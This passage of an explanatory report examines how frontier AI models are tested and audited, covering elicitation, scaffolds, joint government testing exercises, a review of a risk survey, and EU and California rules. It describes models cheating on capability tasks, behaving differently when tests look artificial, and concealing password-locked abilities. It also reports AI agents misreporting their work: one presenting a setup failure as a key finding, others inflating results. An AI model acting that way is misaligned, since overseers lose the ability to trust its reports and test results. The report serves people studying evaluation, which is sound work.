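A ratio of 1,000 means the data would be 1,000 times as likely if the suspect had contributed. The program makes the arithmetic consistent, but people still choose its settings and usually tell it how many contributors to assume. Kalafut (2022) presented a project in which eight laboratories ran 115 mixtures through one such program, STRmix, more than 6,000 times. The project tested whether the ratios for known contributors stayed similar when a laboratory used settings it had not validated itself. The results could help decide whether laboratories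 can safely analyse one another's cases. NIST had asked for evidence that such programs were reliable but, as Kalafut pointed out, had not defined how to measure reliability or how much was enough.

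## Evaluating a frontier model

NIST could tell how well crime laboratories read DNA mixtures because it knew whose DNA it had put in them. People who test frontier AI models rarely have a known answer to check their results against, because the test is their main way of finding out what a model can do.

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could help somebody cause serious harm. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) covers tests of how a model tends to respond rather than what it can do.

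Suppose two teams test the same model on the same 50 tasks, each of which is to break into a small practice network. The developer has promised extra safeguards if the model passes 40% of the tasks. The model passes 14 tasks (28%) with the first team's scaffold and 27 (54%) with the second team's, so only the second result triggers the safeguards. A gap like this could arise at almost any stage of an evaluation.

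### Choosing a threat and writing the tasks

Evaluators start with a risk model, a description of the steps by which an AI system could lead to harm. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) uses risk models to decide which abilities to test and what results should cause concern. If the feared attacker is a beginner, UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* recommends prompts that read like a beginner's, and suggests taking them from recordings of real beginners using AI. UK AISI also found that a model's performance can vary greatly between kinds of cyber work, so a low score in one kind is weak evidence of how it would do in the others.

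That advice is public, but a detailed risk model often depends on sensitive information about attackers and their methods, which governments do not publish. In Collins's terms, this is concealed knowledge. An auditor can get it only from someone who is allowed to share it.

For cyber tests, UK AISI often uses "capture the flag" tasks, in which the model has to find a piece of text hidden in a target computer. Software can score these tasks because the model either finds the text or does not. Task writers can also set milestones, which distinguish a model that nearly succeeded from one that made no progress. Several sets of these tasks are public, including Cybench and Intercode.

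*How to build and maintain an agentic evaluation* (Ghosh, 2026) points out that new tasks need somebody who knows the field. Mismatched salience is likely here. For example, a security specialist might write a task that needs an internet connection and forget to mention it, because every computer at work has one. The specialist also has to judge whether a practice task is similar enough to a real attack to substitute for it. UK AISI has domain experts check this, and a checklist can't replace their judgement.

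### Setting up the scaffold

Shared software has made the next step much easier. UK AISI released the code for Inspect, its free framework for handling prompts, conversations, tools and automatic grading. METR (2026) also released the code for Hawk, its platform for running very large numbers of evaluations in the cloud. Hawk's users include at least one government unit.

Inspect and Hawk are packaged tools that spare an auditor a great deal of programming, but the user still has to choose the settings. These include the token limit, which caps how much text the model can use in an attempt (a token is a word or part of a word), and the temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is.

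These choices can decide the result. OpenAI has observed that the scaffold, which it calls a "harness", can determine whether an ability appears in a test at all. A model might finish a long task in a scaffold that saves its progress and retries failed actions, but never in a simpler one.

Default settings probably also contain knowledge that teams don't recognise they have. A team might get good results partly because its tools show the model long outputs in full, and keep that setting across projects without knowing that it matters. A second team that follows the first team's written method but uses a tool that cuts outputs short would get a lower score and not know why.

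### Getting the model to show what it can do

Evaluators admit most openly to relying on craft when they discuss elicitation. UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* calls it "part science, part craft" and describes current methods as inconsistent and hard to transfer between models and tasks. Elicitation matters because research suggests that doing it well can improve performance as much as using five to twenty times more computing power in training.

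UK AISI spent two months standardising its practice and published a checklist. Under the checklist, researchers first establish a baseline, choose the type of analysis, and run a small pilot. They then look for and fix glaring failures, check that the model uses its tools properly, and try every prompt technique that might help. They report which techniques worked and which failed, so that colleagues don't waste time repeating the failed ones.

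UK AISI also tells researchers to keep the tasks they use for tuning separate from those they use for the final score. Otherwise they may tune their prompts to the scored tasks and overestimate what the model can do. This is an ordinary rule in machine learning that a newcomer can learn from a textbook.

A newcomer cannot learn from the checklist when to stop trying new prompts. There is always another one, and someone has to judge whether it is worth another day. UK AISI leaves the more intuitive and creative parts of elicitation to "evolving norms", which a working group of its staff coordinates. It did this even though it had good reason to write these parts down and had just spent two months writing down the rest.

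Some of what remains is probably ostensive, since an evaluator can show a colleague a model that is close to solving a task more easily than describe one. Some may be uncognised, if an experienced evaluator senses that a model can do better without being able to say how. But evaluators might be able to explain part of it if somebody asked the right question, and UK AISI's account does not separate that part from the rest.

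UK AISI writes its test plans and draft reports before it gets access to a model, but leaves the final prompts and settings out of the plans because it can only find them by working with the model. Even this team says good evaluations need regular technical discussions, including about elicitation, with the company staff who have tested the model most. Those staff may have concealed knowledge that an expert evaluator could use as soon as they shared it.

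UK AISI's quickest tests are automated and take a few days, or one to two weeks including checks and a report, but they give little confidence that the testers have found the most the model can do. Tests with manual elicitation take one to two weeks, and the most thorough ones take several weeks. A company about to release a model may not want to wait that long.

### Reading what the model did

A transcript records everything the model wrote and did during an attempt. UK AISI produces thousands of them, according to its *Assuring Agent Safety Evaluations By Analysing Transcripts* (2025). Nobody can read them all closely, so evaluators use software to find the ones that need attention.

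A group of government institutes tried this in an exercise that Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, describe in detail. To find models that had got stuck, the testers compared each step of a model's written reasoning with the step before, using a measure called Jaccard similarity:

J = (items that appear in both texts) / (items that appear in either text)

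The items are typically words. The testers counted the reasoning as stagnant when J was above 75%. By this rule, one model stagnated in 55.3% of its attempts and the other in 3.6%.

Seah and colleagues treat stagnation as a failing of the model, but the example they print could have other causes. In it, the model writes twice in a row that it is giving up because the system is "consistently unresponsive to tool calls". The model may have been wrong about that, the tools may have stopped working, or the scaffold may have failed to recognise the model's request to stop. The 75% rule can find this passage, but someone has to think to check the logs to learn which of these happened.

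In the same exercise, the two models ran into faults in the simulated computers on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed, according to UK AISI's shorter account, *International joint testing exercise*. An AI model that searched the transcripts flagged failed attempts to reach the internet on nearly all of the roughly 40 hard tasks, but on very few of the easy ones. The missing connection may have made those tasks hard, or the two models may have tried to download things only after everything else had failed. UK AISI says the tasks could still be solved in other ways, but accepts that the faults may have lowered the scores.

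Evaluators can settle many such doubts by having a person solve the task on the same simulated computer. This is easy to put in a checklist, though it takes hours of expert time for every task.

Cheating, by contrast, makes scores too high. A model might find the hidden text in a file that the task's author forgot to delete, or look up a published solution. Scoring software would count either as a pass. Evaluators don't always agree on what counts as cheating, because a real attacker would also use a password that somebody had left exposed.

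A model may also behave differently when something in the task looks artificial, which is called evaluation awareness. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, it was concerned that evaluation awareness might have weakened the results of Anthropic's alignment assessment, which looks for harmful tendencies. It also noted some mild misbehaviour that the assessment had missed. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but it was more confident of this because the model had been in public use for weeks without a major incident. An auditor who has to decide before a release does not have that evidence.

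### Comparing with people and writing the conclusion

A model's score of 28% means little without a human score to compare it with. UK AISI compares models with experts or beginners, depending on the threat. It has to decide how long participants get, whether they can use the internet, and whether to pay them for doing well. Evaluators can record all of these decisions, and a good report could pass on most of the knowledge at this step. It is harder to judge which group best matches the likely attackers.

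In the conclusion, evaluators say what the scores mean for the risk. Before testing begins, UK AISI drafts the headline statements it expects to make. *PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, gives a more general protocol for registering evaluations in advance and reporting them afterwards. Such plans make it harder to explain away an unwelcome result, as they did for the Dutch psychologists.

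But somebody still has to decide how reassuring a low score is, and that depends on how well the team elicited the model's abilities. UK AISI said in 2024 that the science was too young for outside evaluators to certify a system as safe. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports that companies were expanding their work with outside evaluators, but that many questions about the science remained.

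### How two careful teams could disagree

In the earlier invented example, one team's scaffold passes 14 tasks and the other's passes 27. Luck could explain some of the difference, but if we treat the two sets of 50 attempts as independent samples, a gap this large would arise by chance less than one time in a hundred.

Suppose the teams compare their records and find that six of the 13 extra passes came from a higher token limit, four from a tool that showed long outputs in full, and three from a prompt that told the model to list every machine on the network before attacking any of them. Each cause takes one sentence to explain, but the first team could not have found them by rereading its own report, which was honest but described only what the team had done.

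The first team might decide to give the model more attempts. An attacker may need to succeed only once, so evaluators often count a task as passed if any one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt has the same chance p of success and the attempts are independent,

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With p = 0.28 and k = 5, this gives 1 − 0.72⁵, or about 81%. So with the same model and the same scaffold, the score would go from well below the 40% threshold to more than double it.

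However, real attempts are not independent. The 28% is an average over tasks, and some tasks are much harder for the model than others. If the model had an 80% chance on each of 10 tasks, a 30% chance on each of another 20, and no chance on the last 20, the average would still be 28%, but with five attempts it would pass about 53% of the tasks. If it always passed the same 14 tasks and no others, five attempts would still give 28%. Repetition also does not help when the same faulty tool makes every attempt fail.

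The joint exercise shows that repeated attempts at the same task can be far from independent. One model, which Seah and colleagues call Model F, attempted each of 79 Intercode tasks ten times and succeeded in 56.5% of attempts. On 34 of the tasks, all ten attempts gave the same result, whereas we would expect fewer than one such task if every attempt had the same independent chance of success.

The developer's promise in the invented example is vague because the developer never specified whether the 40% threshold applied to one attempt or several. With five attempts, the first team might have crossed the threshold without improving its scaffold.

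Poor technique lowers an AI score, as it lowered the sapphire readings. The sapphire researchers could trust a high reading, but a high AI score is less conclusive because the model may have cheated or the testers may have tuned their prompts on the test tasks. A pass that somebody has checked in the transcript is still good evidence that the model can do that task. A failure is weaker evidence that it can't, because the scaffold may be at fault. Testers face the experimenters' regress again here, since they have no independent check on the scaffold like firing a laser at a lump of concrete.

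Researchers can get closer to a known answer by hiding an ability in a model themselves. *The Elicitation Game* describes language models that researchers trained to conceal an ability unless the user gave a password. Because the researchers knew the ability was there, any failure to find it was a failure of the elicitation technique. An auditor could use such models to test an evaluation team, much as proficiency tests check DNA laboratories. But a deliberately hidden ability may be easier or harder to find than one that appears only with a better scaffold, so a good result would not prove that the team can find the second kind.

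### Governments test the same models

A series of joint exercises by government institutes is the closest thing AI evaluation has to a replication study. The exercises began in late 2024, when the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, which anyone could download. They used public tests, including school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and reading questions, some of which had no answer in the text (SQuAD2.0). The tests were easy for the model, but that did not matter because the purpose was to compare methods.

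The experts met every week and wrote down their settings. On the mathematics problems, all three teams gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, and two of them used the same eight examples. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) reported these scores:

| Test | Singapore | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, first result (% correct) | 89.9 | 94.8 | 96.4 |
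| Mathematics, after joint debugging (% correct) | 96.2 | 94.8 | 96.4 |
| Reading (F1 score, out of 100) | 77.5 | 73.3 | 82.7 |

To explain the gap in mathematics, the teams shared their code and output logs and read the transcripts together. They traced it to the token limits and the way the software extracted the final answer from the model's text. Fixing these cut Singapore's error rate from 10.1% to 3.8%, so the test had caused about six in ten of the model's apparent mistakes.

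Singapore's first result, a score of 89.9%, was believable on its own, and the team had reason to doubt it only because two others had scored higher. The teams' documents were not enough to prevent the problem, but experts from all three sides were able to find it by reading the code and logs. In Collins's terms, the knowledge missing from the documents was relational.

The gap in the reading test arose instead because the teams had put in different amounts of effort, and there was no agreed amount. The American team spent extra time improving its prompts, gave the model detailed instructions and asked it to reason first, while the others gave basic instructions. Debugging could not close this gap. One of the teams' responses was to report a range of scores across different levels of effort, which would also be useful to a regulator.

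The network's second exercise, in February 2025, tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2 in ten languages. The teams agreed on their prompts for the cyber tests before they started, which saved time later. But reviewers who knew the languages found errors in the automatic grading, especially in languages such as Telugu and Farsi. Despite detailed guides and long discussions of the criteria, the reviewers also disagreed with each other about grades, even within one language, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). They wanted more precise rubrics, though they accepted that some subjectivity would remain.

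Results from the third and largest exercise came out in July 2025. One part tested whether AI agents would help with fraud or leak private information. Two AI models also judged the agents' behavior, and people checked their verdicts. One model disagreed with the people in about 23% of cases and the other in about 28%, and in most languages the models were more lenient than the people. Those models are now old, and newer ones may judge better.

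In the other part, members from Britain, Australia and the EU ran cyber tests. They agreed on a common setup of ten attempts per task and 2.5 million tokens per attempt, then changed one setting at a time. This method can uncover unrecognised knowledge, and it showed that several reasonable hunches were wrong.

Model E, for example, reached the token limit on about 81% of the Cybench tasks it failed. Doubling the limit to five million tokens, the obvious fix, made almost no difference because the model used the extra tokens unproductively. When the testers followed standard prompting advice and told Model E to reason step by step, its score on Intercode fell from 67.5% to 62%, and Model F also did slightly worse. An evaluator who had learned these rules of thumb on other models would have been misled, and the testers found that they failed here only by trying them.

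Even the two official accounts of the exercise disagree. Seah and colleagues report that Model E did worse at high temperatures and that Model F was less sensitive, while UK AISI's shorter account reports the reverse. If the full report is right, an evaluator who relied on the shorter one would have taken more care with the wrong model. Someone who had worked on the tests would probably notice the error at once.

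The third exercise also gave a regulator some practice. According to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025), the EU's AI Office was one of the three members that ran the cyber tests. Its staff worked with more experienced testers on an exercise where a mistake would do no harm, which seems a good way to learn, but none of the published accounts includes a measure of what they learned.

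Singapore and South Korea have since run a smaller joint exercise, testing whether agents can complete ordinary office and customer-service tasks without leaking sensitive data (Singapore AISI, *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks*, 2026). The two institutes wanted to look further into a problem from the earlier exercises. Human and automatic graders can reach different verdicts because they interpret the task or its context differently (Singapore AISI, 2026, full paper).

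These exercises were friendlier than a real audit. The models in the first two were open, nobody had a product to defend, and the teams could read one another's code. A company that disagreed with an auditor's score would have less reason to share its logs, and the auditor might never learn which side had made the mistake.

### Sixteen answers to a survey

In February 2026 Anthropic published a risk report arguing that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. The model had done so well on most of Anthropic's autonomy tests that they could no longer rule much out, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff.

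METR (2026) published a review of this part of the report in May. It agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but thought the evidence inadequate to support it. METR's reasons show what outside experts can add to a document that any careful person could read.

The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools and scaffold. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely", meaning a chance below 50%, so a respondent who put the chance at 1% would have ticked the same box as one who put it at 45%. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) recommends adding an option for less than 1%, or letting people write in any percentage.

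Five of the 16 at first gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Anthropic concluded that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold. METR found that one of the five had never directly answered the question, so the correct count was 15. It also noted that following up only with people who gave worrying answers could bias the results, though it saw no sign of strong pressure in the summaries it received.

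The questionnaire's wording may have pushed answers in the same direction. Its opening said the survey was one of the main inputs for ruling a higher risk level in or out. The table with the key question asked about abilities "we don't expect to see" in the next three months.

Sixteen is also a small number. Even if 15 randomly chosen Anthropic researchers had all given the same answer, as many as 18% of the company's researchers could still have disagreed, at 95% confidence.

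Any survey researcher with access to the questionnaire could have spotted the wide answer box and the leading wording, but Anthropic had not published it, so this knowledge was concealed. The miscounted answer came out in correspondence, because METR asked about the follow-ups. Other objections depended on METR's experience. METR had learned from its randomised trials on programmers' productivity that people are poor judges of how much AI changes their own work. It also saw a gap in the argument, because AI could greatly speed up research without fully automating it. An auditor could have found both points in published work, but would have had to know they were relevant.

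METR accepted the conclusion because its own tests had shown what the model could not do, and because the model had been in public use for months without any credible report of it automating a risky field of science. METR said that without this outside evidence it would probably have asked Anthropic for much more information.

METR took just over seven weeks to review this one section, from receiving Anthropic's private material on 6 March to delivering two versions of its review on 27 April. One version covered the original report, and the other accounted for corrections Anthropic was expected to make. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but did not, and it asked for no redactions. The corrections are the closest thing to evidence in this case that the review worked, though nobody knows what another team would have found.

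### Could an AI agent run the evaluation?

AI models can now do much of the programming that an evaluation requires, and they already grade answers and search transcripts. If an agent could also follow a written protocol from beginning to end, an auditor could use it to run the whole evaluation and might not need to learn how to run one themselves.

Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, has tested models on tasks from its own work and graded them as it would an employee. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes the first round, in which Epoch asked GPT-6 Astra to run a pilot experiment on other models. Astra set the token limit too low, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

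Singapore's testers had a similar problem with token limits in 2024. They found it because other teams got a different result and went through the logs with them. GPT-6 Astra had no second team, and it missed a sign that an experienced evaluator would have noticed, since a large share of empty answers usually means something is wrong with the setup. An instruction to investigate every empty answer is easy to write down and might well have prevented this mistake, but it would not prevent other mistakes that nobody had thought to mention.

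Newer models have not closed the gap. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models tested in November met Epoch's standard for employees on any of its tasks. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, though the two are about equal on Epoch's index of general ability. In research tasks, the models tended to rely on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, which is a serious fault in a system meant to check results.

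*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes another Epoch test, in which agents had to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. The best result reached 15% of the human method's gain, and the agents' reports made their results sound better than they were. Evaluators can correct a weak result that is reported accurately, but an inflated report is harder to deal with because an auditor who lacks the skill to run the test may also lack the skill to recognize the exaggeration.

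Agents do much better when a computer can check the answer. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents looked for training methods that would make a model score better on public tests of deception, flattery and eight other kinds of bad behavior. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each, and starting from human ideas did not improve the agents' results. The best methods also worked on larger models and on tests the agents had not used.

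The agents in that study could try something, see the score, and try again. An agent can do some of this in a dangerous-capability evaluation, where it can test hundreds of prompts and keep the ones that raise the score, probably more patiently than a person would. But it has no score to guide it when it has to decide whether a task is broken, whether the model passed by cheating, or whether the model could have done better with a scaffold nobody has tried.

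Models are improving quickly, and Epoch has already dropped a basic chart-making task from its tests because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first attempt. To check whether an agent is ready to run evaluations, an auditor could borrow from the DNA laboratories and plant known faults in an evaluation, such as a token limit that is too low, a task with a missing file, or a flag left in plain sight. The agent would pass only if it reported the faults instead of a conclusion about the model. The same exercise would show whether human auditors had learned to interpret evaluations as well as run them.

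## Written standards for testing and auditing frontier AI

By late 2026, companies releasing frontier models faced binding rules in the EU and California and had a growing number of voluntary guides on how to test the models. These texts are the most direct attempt so far to write down what AI evaluators know. They specify exactly which documents a company must produce and when, but are much vaguer about what makes a test good enough.

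### The main texts and their legal force

The EU AI Act requires companies, in general terms, to evaluate their most advanced general-purpose models, reduce the serious risks they find and report serious incidents. The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, July 2025) supplies the detail. Companies can choose whether to sign the Code, and under its terms, following it is not "conclusive evidence of compliance" with the law. The European Commission describes the chapter as relevant only to the few providers of the most advanced models.

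The Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

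The Code requires tests to have "high scientific and technical rigour", meaning that results should be accurate within the test (internal validity), be a fair guide to how the model behaves outside it (external validity), and come out the same when somebody else repeats the work (reproducibility). Companies must also use up-to-date techniques to elicit their models' abilities, and must usually bring in outside evaluators. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) dropped the planned key performance indicators in favour of sharper reporting duties.

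California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its strictest requirements apply to developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. With each new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments and state the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. Each violation carries a fine of up to $1 million. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk but sets no standard for the tests, so a company could comply by promising weak tests, running them and describing them accurately.

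NIST's guidance is voluntary. Its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces AI 800-2, a draft that NIST released on 30 January 2026 for two months of public comment. The draft covers tests that software runs and scores, from choosing a test to reporting the results. NIST called the practices preliminary and wrote that consistent ones were "only beginning to emerge". A companion NIST paper, AI 800-3, uses data from 22 frontier models to show that a more elaborate statistical model can often measure the uncertainty in a score more precisely than current techniques do.

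The government institutes that ran the joint testing exercises have since renamed their network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. In July 2026 they published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, a guide for new outside evaluators. The guide is voluntary, like the NIST draft it builds on, and adds practical advice on elicitation. It leaves out how to build a test and how to interpret the results, and it refers readers elsewhere for the special problems of testing agents. Evaluators rely most on judgement in these areas, so a newcomer who had mastered the guide would still have much to learn.

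STREAM is a voluntary standard for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI models. Tegan McCaslin and colleagues published it in August 2025 after consulting 23 experts. It lists the details companies should disclose so that outsiders can judge how rigorous a test was, and it includes a three-page template. STREAM could reveal a good deal of concealed knowledge if companies use it.

The international standards body ISO published a standard for managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001, in December 2023. Companies can pay an accredited body to certify that they meet it. The standard covers policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and internal audits, and applies to banks that use AI as well as to frontier developers. It does not set a level of skill for dangerous-capability tests.

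Europe's standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are writing standards for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Once the EU formally recognises such a standard, a company that meets it is presumed to comply with the parts of the Act it covers. The work has run late, which is one reason the Commission proposed postponing the rules. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) gives the new dates as December 2027 for some high-risk systems and August 2028 for those inside regulated products. The Act would also let providers of frontier models rely on a recognised European standard, but for now only the Code is available to them.

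### Which clauses can a stranger check?

A careful person without technical expertise can check some of the clauses in these texts. Checking others requires experience running evaluations, and a few clauses only refer the reader to current expert opinion.

| Text | What it requires | Who can check |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Send the safety framework to the AI Office "within five business days" of approving it | A stranger |
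| EU Code | Report a serious cybersecurity breach "not later than five days" after learning that the model was involved | A stranger |
| SB 53 | Report a critical safety incident "within 15 days" of discovering it | A stranger |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Hold internal audits "at planned intervals" | A stranger |
| EU Code | "Minimise the risk of under-elicitation" | A trained person |
| EU Code | "Match the expected use context" of the model | A trained person |
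| Network guide | Validate AI graders against human judgements "on a representative sample" | A trained person |
| EU Code | Use "at least state-of-the-art techniques" | Whoever knows the latest work |
| EU Code | Appoint "adequately qualified" outside evaluators | Experts who can judge other experts |
| SB 53 | Describe how the framework incorporates "industry-consensus best practices" | The industry |

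An outsider can check the first four by looking at dates and filed documents. Elicitation takes more training because the auditor has to read the logs and notice what the testers failed to try. The last three are harder still because even a trained auditor cannot settle them from the company's records without knowing what others in the field are doing.

The Code defines best practice as what is "accepted amongst providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". Those providers are the companies under supervision. The chairs who led the drafting assumed there would be only about five to 15 such companies, according to their statement in the *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Future of Life Institute's online edition of the text. "State of the art" is a higher bar, meaning "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology", so a company cannot defend a poor method by pointing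 out that its rivals use it too. But many of the people at the forefront work for the same companies, and a regulator may have to ask them what the state of the art is.

Some clauses are harder to check than they look. The Code requires that evaluators have enough time to do the work competently, and gives 20 business days as an example of enough time for most evaluations. An inspector could easily mistake that example for a minimum. To decide whether 12 days was enough, an auditor needs some idea of how long the debugging should have taken.

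The Code also suggests qualifications for evaluation teams, such as a relevant PhD or three years' experience in the field, presumably in part because these are easy to check. But a PhD in virology is weak evidence that someone can spot a broken scaffold, and the Code sensibly requires a team to combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk.

Companies must also give the AI Office at least five random samples of a model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. A stranger can count to five. Suppose that a faulty tool has spoiled one attempt in ten. The chance that five random samples include at least one of the spoiled attempts is

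1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%

With 50 samples it would be over 99%. The AI Office can ask for more samples, but it first has to suspect that it needs them, and someone has to recognise the fault when it appears.

Evaluators can go wrong by following even a precise number mechanically. The network's guide suggests starting with 70–80% of tasks for tuning and 20–30% for scoring. In the earlier invented example with 50 hacking tasks, that leaves at most 15 for scoring. If the model passed four of the 15, a standard 95% interval for its true success rate would run from about 11% to 52%, so the evaluators could not tell whether the rate was above or below the developer's 40% threshold. The guide warns in a footnote that the absolute number of tasks matters more than the percentage.

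### What a written rule can do

Written rules make it possible to compare companies. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) gives an example from OpenAI's report on GPT-6 Astra, a model trained to refuse dangerous requests. When a model refuses a task in a capability test, the testers cannot tell whether it could have completed the task. OpenAI counted refusals as successes because it preferred overestimating the model's abilities to missing a dangerous one.

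If a model completes 20 tasks out of 100, fails 50 and refuses 30, counting refusals as failures gives a score of 20%. Leaving them out gives 29%, and OpenAI's method, which counts them as successes, gives 50%. A regulator who compared two companies without knowing how each treated refusals could easily rank their models in the wrong order. A written sentence explaining how each company scored refusals would prevent this mistake without the regulator having to visit either one.

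Outsiders can also use a common text to make comparisons that nobody asked the companies to make. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared what eight AI companies had disclosed about elicitation with the Code's appendix on the subject. Its table records, for instance, whether a company reported varying the amount of computing power a model could use during a test, but an entry doesn't show that the company did this well. Gaps in the table are still useful because an auditor can ask about them.

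Legal certainty is another benefit, since companies want to know what will satisfy the regulator before they spend the money. The Code offers this certainty most clearly on how a company allocates responsibilities internally. A company that assigns oversight, management, monitoring and assurance of risk in the ways the Code lists is presumed to have met that requirement. Although the Code itself explains the Act, even this part needed further explanation. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published in October, applies three methods of legal interpretation to the commitment and turns part of it into a detailed checklist.

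Written material also saves money for those who arrive later. METR (2025) released a template for a company's safety framework, with example wording that anyone may copy. A small developer can start from that text instead of hiring people who have written a framework before. The network's guide could offer similar savings to evaluators in its members (nine countries and the EU) and elsewhere. In the economists' terms, the cost of the manual is now spread over more readers. But nobody has measured how much time the guide saves, or whether newcomers who use it run better tests than those who don't. A randomised trial like the one in the biology laboratory could measure both.

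Finally, a written record makes an organisation less dependent on a few people. The network tells evaluators to record every setting they tried, including those they discarded, and why they chose the final one. If an evaluator leaves, her successor can then see, for example, that she tried a higher token limit and what happened. Such a record would have helped the makers of Fogbank only a little, since they did not know which ingredient mattered. The Code gives the regulator a similar record by requiring companies to describe how they elicited the model's capabilities. Even if their best methods are trade secrets, companies must give the AI Office the report without redactions, except those that national security laws require.

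### Four levels of assurance

Two audits can follow the same rules but deserve different amounts of trust if one auditor read documents the company chose to supply and the other searched the company's records and interviewed its staff. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that every audit state which of four AI Assurance Levels it reached.

At the lowest level, AAL-1, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can mostly draw conclusions only about a particular system. Brundage and colleagues describe this as the best current practice and recommend it as a minimum for frontier AI generally. At AAL-2, auditors see more confidential information, rely less on the company's word and look at the company as a whole. This is the near-term goal for the leading developers. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out any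 significant deception by the company.

Readers who see that an outside body has "audited" a company may assume that it checked everything, a common misunderstanding that the levels would correct. The levels also give a buyer or an insurer a simple way to ask for a more thorough audit. But they mainly describe how much an auditor can see and how much she takes on trust, and they do not show whether she is competent.

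Brundage and colleagues want auditors to follow a standard process but choose their own methods and adjust the scope as problems emerge. They would add an accreditation scheme and an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit companies listed in the United States. The new body's inspectors would also need to know how to audit frontier AI, so the scheme would reduce the number of people who need that knowledge but would not remove the need for it. Many of the paper's authors work for organisations that test or insure AI systems and might gain from the proposal, but they are also among the few people who know what such an audit would require.

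The proposal's most useful idea may be that an audit's conclusions should expire. An audit report would list the assumptions behind its findings, and the findings would lapse when an assumption stopped being true. For example, if an auditor judged a model safe on the assumption that it had no internet access, the judgement would lapse on the day the company connected it. An outsider could enforce this rule once a skilled auditor had written down the right assumptions.

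### A board to rewrite the rules

In *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards*, Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2024) argue that writing fixed auditing standards for AI is "actively harmful". They expect many bodies to write inconsistent standards that would soon be out of date and that few companies would follow. They propose a permanent board to develop auditing methods and revise them as the technology changes, as similar bodies do in accounting.

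Manheim and colleagues' best evidence that testing rules can quickly become outdated is ChatGPT, which in less than a year moved to a new underlying model and gained the ability to read and make images. Users also found ways to give the models new abilities. Early language models could only produce text, and evaluators assumed that they could not carry out long projects. Then in 2023 a program called AutoGPT linked several copies of a model so that they could pursue a plan in steps. A rule written a few months earlier would have required the wrong tests, and according to Manheim and colleagues, even OpenAI's flexible testing system had not accounted for this development.

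The board would also audit how a company builds its models, since some faults, such as tampered training data, may be invisible in the finished product. It would try to change the culture of companies that had grown complacent about safety.

Two years later, the fear of competing standards looks somewhat exaggerated. The network's guide builds on NIST's draft, METR's template follows the EU Code, and the Code allows companies to rely on international standards that cover the same topics. Much of this consistency may exist because so few people write these documents. A board would also have trouble finding independent experts, because its members would need current knowledge of frontier evaluations, and people who have it tend to work for the developers or depend on them for access. Manheim and colleagues cite drug regulation as a warning about regulatory capture, but a board with few independent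 experts would itself be vulnerable to capture.

### Rules age, and so do the tests they mention

The most obvious weakness of a written rule is that it goes out of date. Under the AI Act, a model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Only a handful of models had passed that threshold when the Act was adopted. By July 2025, the Code's chairs were warning that hundreds might pass it within a few years, in their statement with the Future of Life Institute's edition of the Code. The threshold, which was meant to pick out the most advanced models, would then also cover many ordinary ones, and the AI Office's staff would have less time for each.

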